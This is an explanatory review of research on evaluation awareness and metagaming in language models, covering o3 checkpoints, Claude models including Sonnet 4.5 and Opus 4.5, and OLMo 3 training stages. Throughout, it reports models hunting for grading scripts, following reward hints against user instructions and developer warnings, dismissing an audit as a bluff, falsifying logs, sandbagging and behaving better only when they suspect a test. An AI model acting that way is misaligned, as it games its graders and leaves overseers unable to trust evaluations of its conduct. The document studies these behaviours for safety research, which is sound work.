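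The follow-up by Højmark and colleagues partly repeats the result on new tests, which put the grader's preferences in conflict with those of the user or the developer. Metagaming was again more common at the late checkpoint. However, the two checkpoints hardly differed in how often they openly reasoned about satisfying a grader (30–32% of transcripts) or took an action that seemed aimed at one (39–42%). Højmark and colleagues suspect that metagaming itself makes these rates hard to interpret, because the late checkpoint considers so many theories about a test's purpose that its final action is hard to trace to any of them. They concede that the rates could also be similar because the model had not come to care more about its grader. When they used further training to change the checkpoints' beliefs about the grader, the late checkpoint's behaviour followed the grader more closely than the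 early one's.

On the new tests, the models searched for grading scripts or rubrics in roughly a quarter to a third of the attempts where they had a command line, and the late checkpoint did so more often. Hobbhahn recalls scenarios where it started looking for the grader before reading the task. He guessed that some training environments had accidentally contained grader files, and that reading them had helped the model earn reward. The very low rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments counts somewhat against this guess, although a model could read a grader and then pass its checks without cheating.

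### Longer reasoning, sharper detection or worse behaviour

Models trained by reinforcement learning often write longer reasoning as training goes on, which leaves more room for remarks about tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked for this effect in a scenario called Log Falsification. The model runs a treatment plant, under instructions that strongly push it to keep the plant going, and has to record readings that exceed a permitted threshold. The scenario tests whether it will falsify the log to avoid penalties. Over the training run, the share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning per attempt stayed roughly constant, so length can't explain the rise in this scenario.

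The reasoning would also have to become implausibly long for length to explain the main result. If every stretch of reasoning has the same small chance of containing a remark about alignment tests, raising the share of attempts with such a remark from 2% to 20.6% would require reasoning $\ln(1-0.206)/\ln(1-0.02)\approx 11$ times as long. Work on other models also suggests that length isn't the main factor. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Aranguri that inserts a test-aware sentence between a model's own sentences and measures the probability the model assigns to it. The method could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts before the model had written any reasoning, which implies that the prompt largely determines whether a model will mention a test.

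A second possibility is that the model got better at noticing tests, or became more likely to mention the tests it noticed. Sandbagging QA, a set of questions that the model has an incentive to get wrong on purpose, is a useful comparison because the model learns from the prompt that it is being evaluated. In the standard version, scoring above a certain threshold blocks the model's deployment, while in the other version, scoring below that threshold does. The researchers tried many definitions of evaluation awareness, and found that it rose significantly over the run only in the version where a high score blocks deployment.

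Both versions make it equally clear that the model is being tested, so a model that had only become better at noticing tests should have shown no difference between them. The versions differ in whether thinking about the test is useful. When a good score also leads to deployment, the model can simply answer the questions. When a good score has a bad consequence, the model has to decide what the evaluation is actually testing. The difference in results fits the idea that training strengthened reasoning about graders in situations where it is useful. It is weaker evidence against the general-capability explanation, because a more capable model might also be better at seeing that only one version contains a trap.

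The model might also have thought more about oversight because it was behaving worse, just as someone who lies more has more reason to worry about getting caught. In Powerseeking Survey Falsification, the model fills in a private survey that will determine what it may do in a later deployment, then must give a copy to an "AI Safety Review Board". The board will deny the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking, and the misaligned action is to falsify the copy. During the run, the model reasoned more about oversight and considered a wider range of ideas about what was being rewarded. Its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it had started.

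Worse behaviour therefore can't explain the extra metagaming in this scenario, nor did the extra metagaming improve the model's behaviour. But the rate of misaligned actions was high from the start, so it had limited room to grow. In many of the other alignment scenarios, misaligned actions increased or stayed similarly high. The researchers also looked for signs of a general turn towards bad character, such as the villainous personas that some models adopt after training on narrow misbehaviour. They found none in the model's reasoning or when they ran part of another study's test suite for this effect.

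Steering should have been a more direct test, but the results were mixed. The researchers pushed the late checkpoint's internal activations towards "evaluation" or towards "deployment". The same kind of steering made the model more aligned in some scenarios and less aligned in others, and in some cases pushing in either direction removed the misaligned actions. OpenAI takes this as support for its view that the contrast between evaluation and deployment is not the right concept for this model. That may be so, but because opposite pushes sometimes had the same effect, it is also possible that any strong push disrupts the model's plans, which would reveal little about the concepts it uses.

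### A choice between odd and even

The alignment scenarios are long and ambiguous, so it is hard to tell what a model is responding to. The number task in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* is much simpler. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late checkpoint of the o3 run. The user asks for a random odd number, but a stray-looking block of metadata shows that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should produce an even number and answers 4.

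The model was responding to what the field meant, and not just to the presence of a conspicuous hint in a short prompt. The researchers tested this by renaming the field. When the name referred to something bad, such as a cost or a loss, the model didn't follow the hint. When the name was "score" or "grade", the model followed the hint more and more often as training went on. The wording of the instruction affected the results a lot, but the late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than both the early checkpoint and the released o3.

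The late checkpoint also followed the hint when the researchers encoded it in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language in which a short phrase takes up hundreds of symbols. By the end of the run, the model could decode the hint by reasoning alone. This result partly reflects capability, since a weaker model couldn't have used the hint. The plain versions of the test don't have this problem, because finding an odd or even number is trivial for both checkpoints.

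Warnings reduced the behaviour but did not end it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when told that this would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it. The stated audit rate had some effect, but the model sometimes followed the hint even when an audit was almost certain. Another prompt included a warning that a human would review the model's reasoning if it violated the user's instructions. In some attempts, the model persuaded itself that this was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to check.

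These results show that the model's behaviour changed, not only what it writes, but they come from a very artificial prompt. Few users send a request with a field that contradicts it, and a model that treats the field as the real instruction isn't necessarily seeking reward. The warnings make this innocent explanation less plausible, because they state explicitly which answer the developers want.

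### What later training changed

After the capability run, OpenAI gave o3 further training, including safety training, before releasing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compare the late checkpoint with the released model in three of the alignment scenarios. One of them, Impossible Coding Task, gives the model a software problem it cannot solve and tests whether it falsely claims to have solved it.

| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
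|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Metagaming barely changed in one scenario, more than doubled in another and almost disappeared in the third. The increase in Sandbagging QA shows that capability training isn't the only stage that can encourage metagaming. The released o3 also underperformed on purpose more often in that scenario, apparently at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or capabilities. The comparison has only two points, so it can't show which part of the later training caused any of these changes.

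In Log Falsification, the model almost stopped both falsifying the log and writing about how someone might score it. It may have learned to report the readings honestly, and so no longer need to reason about the grader. Or it may still base its choice on what it expects a grader to reward, but no longer write this down. OpenAI considers both possible and was still working on a way to tell them apart when it published the study.

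Safety training could reduce a model's written reasoning about graders even if nobody rewarded the model for hiding it. A model that has learned to reason from written principles, as in the anti-scheming experiment, may discuss ethical conflicts in terms of those principles instead of graders, whether or not its reasons for acting have changed. At least one other model also seems to be aware of graders without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

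The average for alignment-test remarks fell as well. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn puts the rate for the released o3 at about 2%, roughly the same as at the start of the capability run. If the two figures come from comparable tests, later training removed most of the stated awareness that had built up during the run. A developer who looked only at the released model would have seen a low rate and missed the rise. The rate of such remarks in a released model is therefore a poor guide to what its capability training did.

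The discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* concerns the same uncertainty. The released o3 followed the reward hint less often than the late checkpoint. One commenter argued that safety training had probably achieved this mostly for the right reasons, since OpenAI was unlikely to have trained on prompts like these. The post's author replied that when o3 ignores the hint, it writes at length about being in an alignment evaluation, and the author offered to bet that this awareness strongly influences its choice. The author had not yet tested this by removing the remarks and letting the model continue.

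### Training against scheming

The researchers had run that test in the 2025 study, on different scenarios. When they deleted the model's remarks that it was being tested and had it continue without them, the rate of covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13% to 24%. Inserting such remarks into reasoning that had none lowered the rate from 24% to 18%. So the model behaved better partly because it thought it was being tested. Hobbhahn wondered in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* why the inserted remarks didn't bring the rate down to zero. One possible reason is that a single remark is only one of many considerations in a long chain of reasoning.

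For the anti-scheming training, the researchers trained the released versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini on simple scenarios in which the model could finish its task only by secretly breaking a rule, and rewarded it for refusing. A second group of scenarios, in which the model could resolve the conflict openly, kept it from learning to refuse everything. On 26 different test environments, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But o3 also remarked more often that its alignment was being tested, with the rate rising from about 2% to about 5%. The rate for o4-mini also reached about 5%.

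Part of the improvement may therefore come from test recognition rather than from honesty, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also notes. But stated awareness can explain at most about 5 of the 12.6 percentage points, and only if every remark in that 5% of attempts prevented a covert action. Awareness that the model didn't write down could have contributed more.

Hobbhahn concluded that anti-scheming training increases awareness somewhat, but much less than an ordinary capability run. The totals support this, since awareness rose about 3 percentage points during the anti-scheming training and almost 19 during the capability run. But the capability run probably involved much more training. Researchers later gave the anti-scheming model additional coding practice that used more than 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training. OpenAI hasn't published the size of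 the o3 capability run, which Hobbhahn calls big. If it was also 100 times larger, the anti-scheming training raised awareness about sixteen times as much per unit of computing power. Scenarios that resemble alignment tests may therefore be the stronger influence, and capability training may have the larger total effect only because there is so much more of it.

The additional coding practice also tested whether the anti-scheming training would last. The rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.9%, and the share of attempts in which the model cited its principles fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. The model increasingly put finishing the task ahead of avoiding deception. Schoen and Nitishinskaya briefly mention that when OpenAI gave more capability training to models that had already been through safety training, their reasoning about the reward process increased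 again. This is closer to an experiment than the original o3 run, because the increase followed a deliberate return to capability training. But the researchers did not investigate it in depth, and the extra training may also have made the models more capable.

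## What happened when Claude's training scenarios resembled its alignment tests?

o3 began to talk about alignment tests during a run that contained no alignment scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a different kind of training: some of its scenarios closely resembled the tests that Anthropic used to assess it. Its case bears most directly on a narrow claim, that training on scenarios close to an alignment test teaches a model to recognise such tests or to behave differently in them. The training-environment explanation needs a broader claim, that artificial graded tasks in general have this effect, including coding exercises that have nothing to do with honesty or sabotage. The narrow claim could be true even if the broad one is false.

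Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, describes 100 honeypots very similar to scenarios used in training. In one of them, the model is an assistant at a company and has been leaking the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to uncover this, but a maintenance window gives the model a chance to delete the files without leaving a trace. In over 80% of the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none of them. An earlier snapshot from the same training made such remarks less often and occasionally misbehaved.

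### Where the remarks appeared

Two outside groups also found that Sonnet 4.5 talked about tests more than earlier Claude models did. AISI counted unprompted remarks about testing in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The two groups used different scenarios, so their percentages can't be compared directly with each other.

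When AISI asked the model to sort test environments from real ones, however, it did about as well as earlier models. Anthropic concludes that the ability to recognise tests may have existed near the start of post-training (everything after pretraining), and that later training made the recognition more salient. This resembles the o3 result, where the model also mentioned tests more often without getting better at identifying them. The finding fits poorly with the simplest version of the general-capability explanation, in which models talk about tests more because they have become better at detecting them.

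Anthropic also looked for such remarks in the model's behaviour during training. It summarised a large share of that behaviour from the later stages, including the period when the awareness emerged, had another model score the summaries, and read the transcripts that stood out. Most of the remarks came from environments about high-stakes alignment problems. In a smaller search of the model's dangerous-capability evaluations, Anthropic found no sign of awareness.

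The narrow claim predicts this, but so does the spillover account, as it did for o3. A search for awareness of testing could also easily miss a coding transcript that contains speculation about what the hidden tests contain, because such speculation is normal in programming.

Similarity to the training data is a poor predictor of how often the model made these remarks. On Research Sabotage, in which a model can sabotage a competing AI's research, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in all 50 prompts Anthropic tried. On Financial Crimes, in which it can frame a user for a serious crime, it did so in only 10%. Both tests belong to a handbuilt suite, separate from the 100 honeypots. They may also have been close to the training data, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, implies that Sonnet 4.5 had trained on prompts resembling that suite. Anthropic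 doesn't measure how close each set of prompts was to the training data.

Part of the variation probably comes from how contrived a scenario looks. Anthropic says that the evaluations with many remarks about being tested were generally ones in which a human reader would also have suspected a test. Anthropic also used an automated auditor, a model that invents scenarios and plays the user. Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of a test, or refused because of it, in about 13% of the auditor's transcripts. Its awareness scores were about 25% higher without the filter that rejected the auditor's least plausible messages. In a more realistic scenario, set inside Anthropic's own codebase and coding tool, Anthropic found such remarks in only 5% of attempts.

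### What changed inside the model

Anthropic compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activations into many features, each of which tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. On the 100 honeypots, the feature that grew most responds to fake or suspicious content. Features for machine-generated text, fiction and discussions of AI safety also grew on some of the alignment tests. The researchers measured the honeypots using only the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the model's own remarks can't have caused the growth there.

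The change was much less general than it would have been if Sonnet 4.5 had learned to expect every task to be artificial. The features hardly changed on random documents of the kind used in pretraining. Many changed on ordinary chat questions, but the ten that grew most mainly marked the layout of a chat, and none concerned fakeness or fiction. If the model had learned that expectation, some features for fakeness or fiction should have grown on the chat questions too.

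In another experiment, the researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and picks the next token on that basis. The researchers replaced Sonnet 4.5's logits with

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{4.5}+\alpha\,(\ell_{4.5}-\ell_{4}).$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives Sonnet 4, $\alpha=0$ gives Sonnet 4.5, and $\alpha=1$ gives a model that exaggerates whatever changed between the two. This amplified model said more often than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, and often said so earlier in its answer. In one honeypot, a board is considering splitting up the monitoring system that the model runs. Sonnet 4.5 began by analysing the costs, while the amplified model immediately objected that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Some suspicion was therefore present in Sonnet 4.5's token scores even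 when it wrote nothing about a test. Because the comparison is between two generations of model, it can't show whether the suspicion came from the honeypots in training or from greater capability.

### Suppressing the suspicion

To find out whether the suspicion affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed 14 internal directions one at a time while the model worked through the honeypots. Ten were features from the autoencoder. The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model talk about tests less. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, mostly in 1–5% of the honeypots and at worst in 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features never led to misbehaviour, so disturbing the model alone doesn't explain the effect.

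| Test set | Remarks about testing | Misbehaviour, normal | Misbehaviour, worst case under suppression | Misbehaviour, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots very similar to training | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research Sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial Crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Sonnet 4.5 improved on Sonnet 4 by about 11 percentage points on the honeypots, and suppression undid 8 or 9 of those points. On Research Sabotage it improved by over 40 points, and suppression undid only a few. Taken at face value, these results mean that test awareness explains most of the improvement on the honeypots, which are known to be close to the training data, but little of it on Research Sabotage, even though the model talked about tests more there. This is the system card's best evidence for the narrow claim, at least as a claim about behaviour.

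But the comparison is rough. Picking the worst result out of 14 attempts overstates the typical effect. With 50 prompts, one misbehaving answer counts as 2%, so the Research Sabotage result is hard to distinguish from no effect. Suppression may also leave some awareness in place, which would make the comparison understate the effect.

Suppression also changed some answers that hadn't mentioned testing. In the scenario with the leaked techniques, Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses to delete the files and doesn't mention a test. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Hobbhahn asks how developers should interpret a result in which 20% of answers state awareness, since the model may also be aware in the other 80% without saying so. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this does happen, though perhaps not often. In a separate analysis of 1,000 ordinary answers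 from an earlier snapshot, the four features that had grown during training only weakly predicted which of the answers that didn't mention testing would be misaligned.

Perhaps suppression made the model worse at thinking. It deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which Anthropic found unusual. Another example fits this explanation less well, because the model understood the rule it broke. The automated auditor had the model train a classifier and gave it real user data marked "Do Not Use". When the feature for fake content was suppressed, the model wrote that using the data would violate the stated policy, and then used it.

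Suppression raised the earlier snapshot's rate of misbehaviour more than the final model's, in some cases to above Sonnet 4's. If the later training had mainly taught the model to behave well when it noticed a test, suppression should have raised misbehaviour more at the end of training than earlier on. Anthropic infers that the model's behaviour also improved in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. Two features linked to harmful AI personas and to descriptions of misaligned AIs also weakened over training, which supports this inference. However, suppression removed nearly all remarks about testing from the earlier snapshot but not from the final model, so the final model's misbehaviour may have risen less partly because its awareness of tests was harder to remove.

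### Did the training cause the gaming?

The AI safety researchers Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt argue that training on scenarios like alignment tests caused Sonnet 4.5's evaluation gaming. They start from the system card's findings that mentions of being evaluated are much more common in Sonnet 4.5's outputs than in Sonnet 4's, and that this seems to make the model look better behaved in alignment evaluations. These findings alone don't establish that the training was the cause, because they would look much the same if a more capable model had noticed the tests without help from its training.

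Such training could backfire. In a training honeypot, a model that reasons "this would be wrong, so I won't do it" gets the same reward as one that reasons "this is a test of my honesty, so I won't do it". The second line of reasoning always works in training, because every honeypot there is staged, and it may be easier to learn if the scenarios share obvious features. A model that relies on it has been given no reason to refuse when an opportunity looks real. The scenarios were presumably meant to teach good conduct in high-stakes situations, but such a model would have learned it only for staged ones.

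Anthropic accepts part of this. It says it doesn't fully know where the behaviour came from, but expects it is related to harmlessness training that had come to cover behaviours broadly similar to some of those tested. It disagrees more about the effect of the awareness. It thinks recognising a test may simply remind a model of its ethical principles. It found no sign of a strategy to fool the evaluators, and with that awareness suppressed, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue goals of its own.

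That distinction matters more for how much to worry about the model's motives than for whether to trust the tests. A model that needs a reminder to behave well will behave worse in deployment, where it may not get one, so its test scores will overstate how well it behaves there, whether or not it was trying to deceive.

On the size of the effect, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* (2025) replies that Sonnet 4.5 also improved in parts of the evaluation where it had little context and could have met the same situation in deployment, so it could not have known it was being tested. This is a good reason to think much of the improvement was real. It is also compatible with Pan and Greenblatt's claim about the cause, since a training method can make a model better in general and also teach it to game certain tests.

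The argument lacks a comparison between Sonnet 4.5 and a second version trained in the same way but without the honeypots. Anthropic didn't publish one, and the nearest substitute is a comparison with its next large model.

### Removing the honeypots

When training Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic removed the parts of training that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, and used no honeypot-like prompts. Instead, it used requests from users whose problems had a convenient but unethical solution, and taught the model to reason carefully about how to respond. It did not penalise the model for mentioning tests. A penalty could have made the model mention tests less often without making it less aware of them.

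AISI found less stated awareness in an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, but it later rose back to about Sonnet 4.5's level. That rules out a strong version of the narrow claim, in which honeypots in training are the only cause of such remarks. Honeypots could still have been a cause in Sonnet 4.5, and something else could have caused the remarks in Opus 4.5.

The later rise happened during training without honeypots, which is consistent with the broad claim, but Anthropic suspects a more specific cause. It had trained Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind a user's prompt, and one possible motive for a strange or tempting prompt is to test the model. Anthropic thinks the model learned to consider this possibility and then did so in evaluations that pressured it to misbehave. Anthropic offers this hypothesis as a partial explanation and reports no experiment that isolates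 the effect of this training.

If the hypothesis is right, both claims are partly right. Training has to reward the model for asking why somebody is making a request, but it doesn't have to look like an alignment test to teach the model to recognise one. Ordinary coding tasks seldom reward that question. They may reward the similar question of what the hidden tests will check, and the o3 results suggest that this can be enough. Opus 4.5 also trained on many other kinds of task, and the published results don't separate their effect from that of the training on motives.

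Anthropic also looked for what Opus 4.5 associated with its tests by giving it a transcript and having it write the user's next message. Given transcripts from the handbuilt alignment suite, the model sometimes had the user say that this was a test, and in rare cases it wrote instructions for grading the transcript. It did the same in some training environments about user well-being, a subject very different from blackmail and sabotage. The model had evidently learned that transcripts of these kinds tend to be graded. This is a small piece of evidence for something broader than the narrow claim, although well-being scenarios, unlike bug fixes, are still about the model's conduct.

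Opus 4.5 differed from Sonnet 4.5 more in the steering results than in its remarks about being tested. Suppressing similar directions in Opus 4.5 again reduced its talk of tests, but increased misbehaviour only slightly and in only a few settings. It had no effect on Research Sabotage or on a test of framing someone for crimes. Suppressing some of the directions slightly increased blackmail, while suppressing random ones did not. In the automated audits, random features also produced part of the effect. Suppressing some directions made the model behave better on tests of flattery and of deceiving users. Anthropic concludes that awareness influenced Opus 4.5's behaviour noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5's.

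If so, removing the honeypots may have reduced evaluation gaming without reducing the talk of tests. That would fit Pan and Greenblatt's version of the narrow claim quite well, because their version is about gaming. It would also fit the idea that honeypots teach a model to refuse because it is in a test, whereas lessons about motives only teach it to mention that it might be in one. But Anthropic warns that the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable, because it used somewhat different directions and different tests. A weaker effect could also mean that the new directions captured less of whatever the model uses to recognise a test.

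Successful reward hacking doesn't seem to be what makes Claude models talk about tests. Anthropic reports that, in a subset of the training environments, a classifier flagged hacking in 10% of Opus 4.1's attempts, 2% of Sonnet 4.5's and 1% of Opus 4.5's. Yet talk of tests rose sharply from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.5 and stayed high in Opus 4.5. These figures are evidence against one version of the broad claim, in which models become aware of tests because sloppy graders reward them for looking for loopholes. They don't rule out the version that the o3 study suggests, in which thinking about the grader is rewarded mostly through ordinary successes.

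Opus 4.5 is a poorly controlled experiment because Anthropic changed several things at once. It removed the honeypots from training and added lessons about motives, and the model was also more capable than Sonnet 4.5. Greater capability could explain the final level of test awareness, but it explains the early drop less well, because the early snapshot of Opus 4.5 talked about tests less than Sonnet 4.5 did. We don't know how capable that snapshot was, though, and since its training was unfinished, it may have been no more capable than Sonnet 4.5.

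### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's tests began to change after Sonnet 4.5. In its system card for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish full results from its handbuilt suite of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. Haiku 4.5 had clearly recognised all three as tests, and the suite consisted of many variants of the same three stories, so Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised them when it didn't say so. By Opus 4.5, Anthropic no longer used the suite as its main evidence about this kind of misbehaviour. Dropping the tests that models recognise most easily is sensible for assessing a model, but it makes a trend harder to measure.

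Haiku 4.5 is a small model, yet it clearly recognised the scenarios. If recognition depended only on capability, smaller models in a family should recognise tests less often than larger ones. We can't tell whether this was true of Haiku 4.5 without rates for comparable tests, and these scenarios were obvious enough that noticing them may not take much capability.

Outside testers also had trouble with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Apollo Research reportedly felt unable to draw conclusions about the model's alignment from its tests because the model recognised them so often. METR reportedly found that the model behaved differently on a test's original prompts than on paraphrased versions. This difference suggests that the model was responding to particular wording as well as to the situation described. It could have learned the wording from training on similar prompts, as the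 narrow claim holds, or from published copies of the test in its pretraining data. A purely general improvement in inference explains the difference less well, because a paraphrase describes the same situation.

This problem is harder to correct in alignment tests than in capability tests. When a better detection method flagged 11 more unintended solutions by Opus 4.6 on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved 8 of the 11, and its score in that setup fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. An alignment test has no leak to block, so testers would have to remove the model's belief that it is being tested, which they can do only imperfectly.

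Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls its gains on many capability benchmarks a striking leap. Its stated awareness grew far less, by the roughly 30% mentioned earlier, and *Evaluation Awareness* adds that the clear cases came mainly from the most extreme scenarios. If awareness simply followed capability, it should have grown more. This is only modest evidence against the general-capability explanation, because a more capable model might recognise a test without writing that it has, and a count of written remarks can miss that.

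Another problem with the Mythos Preview assessment, according to Redwood Research, is that success in aligning a model and success in assessing it may not be independent. Training scenarios that resemble the tests are one link between the two, because they could teach a model to behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Such a model would pass the tests but misbehave when it thought a situation was real.

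*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw more stated awareness of being tested in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but results from Petri, the open-source version of Anthropic's auditing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic seems confident that the Petri result is wrong. It may be, but a trend whose direction depends on the measuring tool is too weak to support one explanation of its cause over another.

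The reasoning text has also become less reliable as evidence. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It also reports significant rates of test awareness and reasoning about grading in Mythos 5, some of it unstated. A judge will probably miss more remarks about testing when the reasoning is dense, so test awareness could rise even if the count of remarks stays flat.

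Accidental training on the reasoning text would cause a similar problem. Anthropic says it did not train on Opus 4.5's reasoning, but it reportedly trained on the reasoning of some later models by mistake. If a grader sees the reasoning and rewards answers whose reasoning doesn't mention tests, the model can learn to leave such remarks out. If the grader rewards careful reasoning about a prompt's purpose, the model may mention tests more. A difference between two models' remarks about tests may therefore come from what the grader rewarded.

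Anthropic now measures awareness partly inside the model. The 43% that cheema reports for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, is one such measurement. It can't be compared directly with AISI's 16.6% or with the 80% for Sonnet 4.5, which was based on written remarks on 100 honeypots chosen for their temptations, so the three figures don't show whether awareness rose or fell.

The cause of any rise up to Mythos 5.2 would also be unclear. The model is considerably more capable than its predecessors. The blogger Zvi estimates that its gain over Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's capability index is equivalent to almost doubling its chance of success at a given task. He also notes that Anthropic's summary of how it trained the model doesn't differ meaningfully from earlier ones. The summary is too general to show whether the mix of training environments changed along with the model's capability.

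## Which training stage raises test recognition in an open model?

OLMo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), allows a cleaner comparison of training stages than o3 or the Claude models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage, and Ai2 has released the training data and intermediate checkpoints. The models are small, with 7 or 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The "Think" versions write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count remarks about being tested.

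Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B Think* lists three stages after the base model: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A later version, OLMo 3.1 32B Think, has the same base, SFT and DPO models and differs only in the RLVR stage. Ai2 resumed the RLVR run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, going over the same dataset again, and extended it from 750 steps to 2,300.

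In a study by AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire, verbalised awareness nearly doubled between the two versions (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026, *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*). The versions share all their training up to the end of DPO, so the extra RLVR is almost certainly the cause. But the extra RLVR also made the model more capable. Its scores rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. The comparison therefore doesn't show which effect of the extra RLVR raised awareness.

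### Up, down and up again

Bharadwaj and Kirk tracked remarks about being tested throughout training. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 prompts and sampled eight answers per prompt. The prompts were harmful requests, jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and agentic misuse scenarios from five safety benchmarks. A judge model flagged any answer whose reasoning explicitly mentioned that the model might be under evaluation.

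Such remarks were very rare after pretraining, appearing in about 1.2% of the model's chains of reasoning at the last pretraining checkpoint. Over pretraining, the model mostly got better at producing a recognisable chain of reasoning, which it did in 68% of attempts by the end.

Between that last checkpoint and SFT, Ai2 trains the base model further on selected data and then on long documents. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the selected data. In Bharadwaj and Kirk's comparison of the later stages, the finished base model starts at roughly 15%, so some of the rise seems to come before SFT.

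During SFT, the rate was high from the first measured checkpoint and then drifted down slightly. It was much lower at the single checkpoint that Ai2 released from the DPO stage. It rose again over ten checkpoints of RLVR, by about 1.5 times on average and by 2 to 2.5 times on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic and detailed prompts. The larger ratio on Fortress doesn't show that training had a stronger effect on realistic prompts, because Fortress also had the lowest rate of remarks, and the same percentage-point increase produces a larger ratio when the starting rate is lower.

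The rise through RLVR was uneven. Eight answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so Bharadwaj and Kirk estimate that each point on their curves carries only as much information as about 200 independent answers. At a true rate of 20%, that gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, enough to hide small changes. However, the rates on the five benchmarks mostly rose and fell together, which separate sampling errors would be unlikely to produce. The model's general tendency to mention tests seems to have varied during training, with each benchmark triggering it to a different degree.

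### Learning the remarks by imitation

A simple explanation for the SFT stage is that the example answers contain such remarks. Bharadwaj and Kirk found 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data, and ran their judge on the answers to each prompt.

| Answers to the same 6,735 prompts | Model that wrote them | Share with a remark about being tested |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |
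| Preferred answers in DPO | Qwen3 32B | 8% |
| Rejected answers in DPO | Qwen3 0.6B | 1.6% |

In SFT, the model learns to predict the example answer one token at a time, including the reasoning before it. Suppose, as a simplification, that every answer either contains a remark about testing or doesn't. If a share $q$ of the examples contains one and the model produces one with probability $p$, the average loss is

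$$L=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. A model that starts at 1% and trains on examples with a rate of 21% therefore becomes more likely to make the remark until it does so about 21% of the time. The remark doesn't have to help with anything. The model need not have worked out that the prompts come from a benchmark either, since it only has to learn that reasoning about a request like this often includes such a sentence.

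Raising test recognition does not take many examples. The 32B model's SFT data contains about 86,000 safety prompts among 2.25 million examples. If DeepSeek-R1 made these remarks at the same rate on all of the safety prompts, about 18,000 examples would contain one, or 0.8% of the dataset. They would be concentrated on harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, which Bharadwaj and Kirk also used to test the model.

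Imitation explains how OLMo got the habit of remarking on tests, but not how DeepSeek-R1 got it. DeepSeek-R1's developer trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, so graded tasks may have strengthened the habit before OLMo copied it. DeepSeek-R1 could equally have learned the habit from text. Other developers also train models on answers from earlier models, so such remarks may spread by imitation well beyond OLMo.

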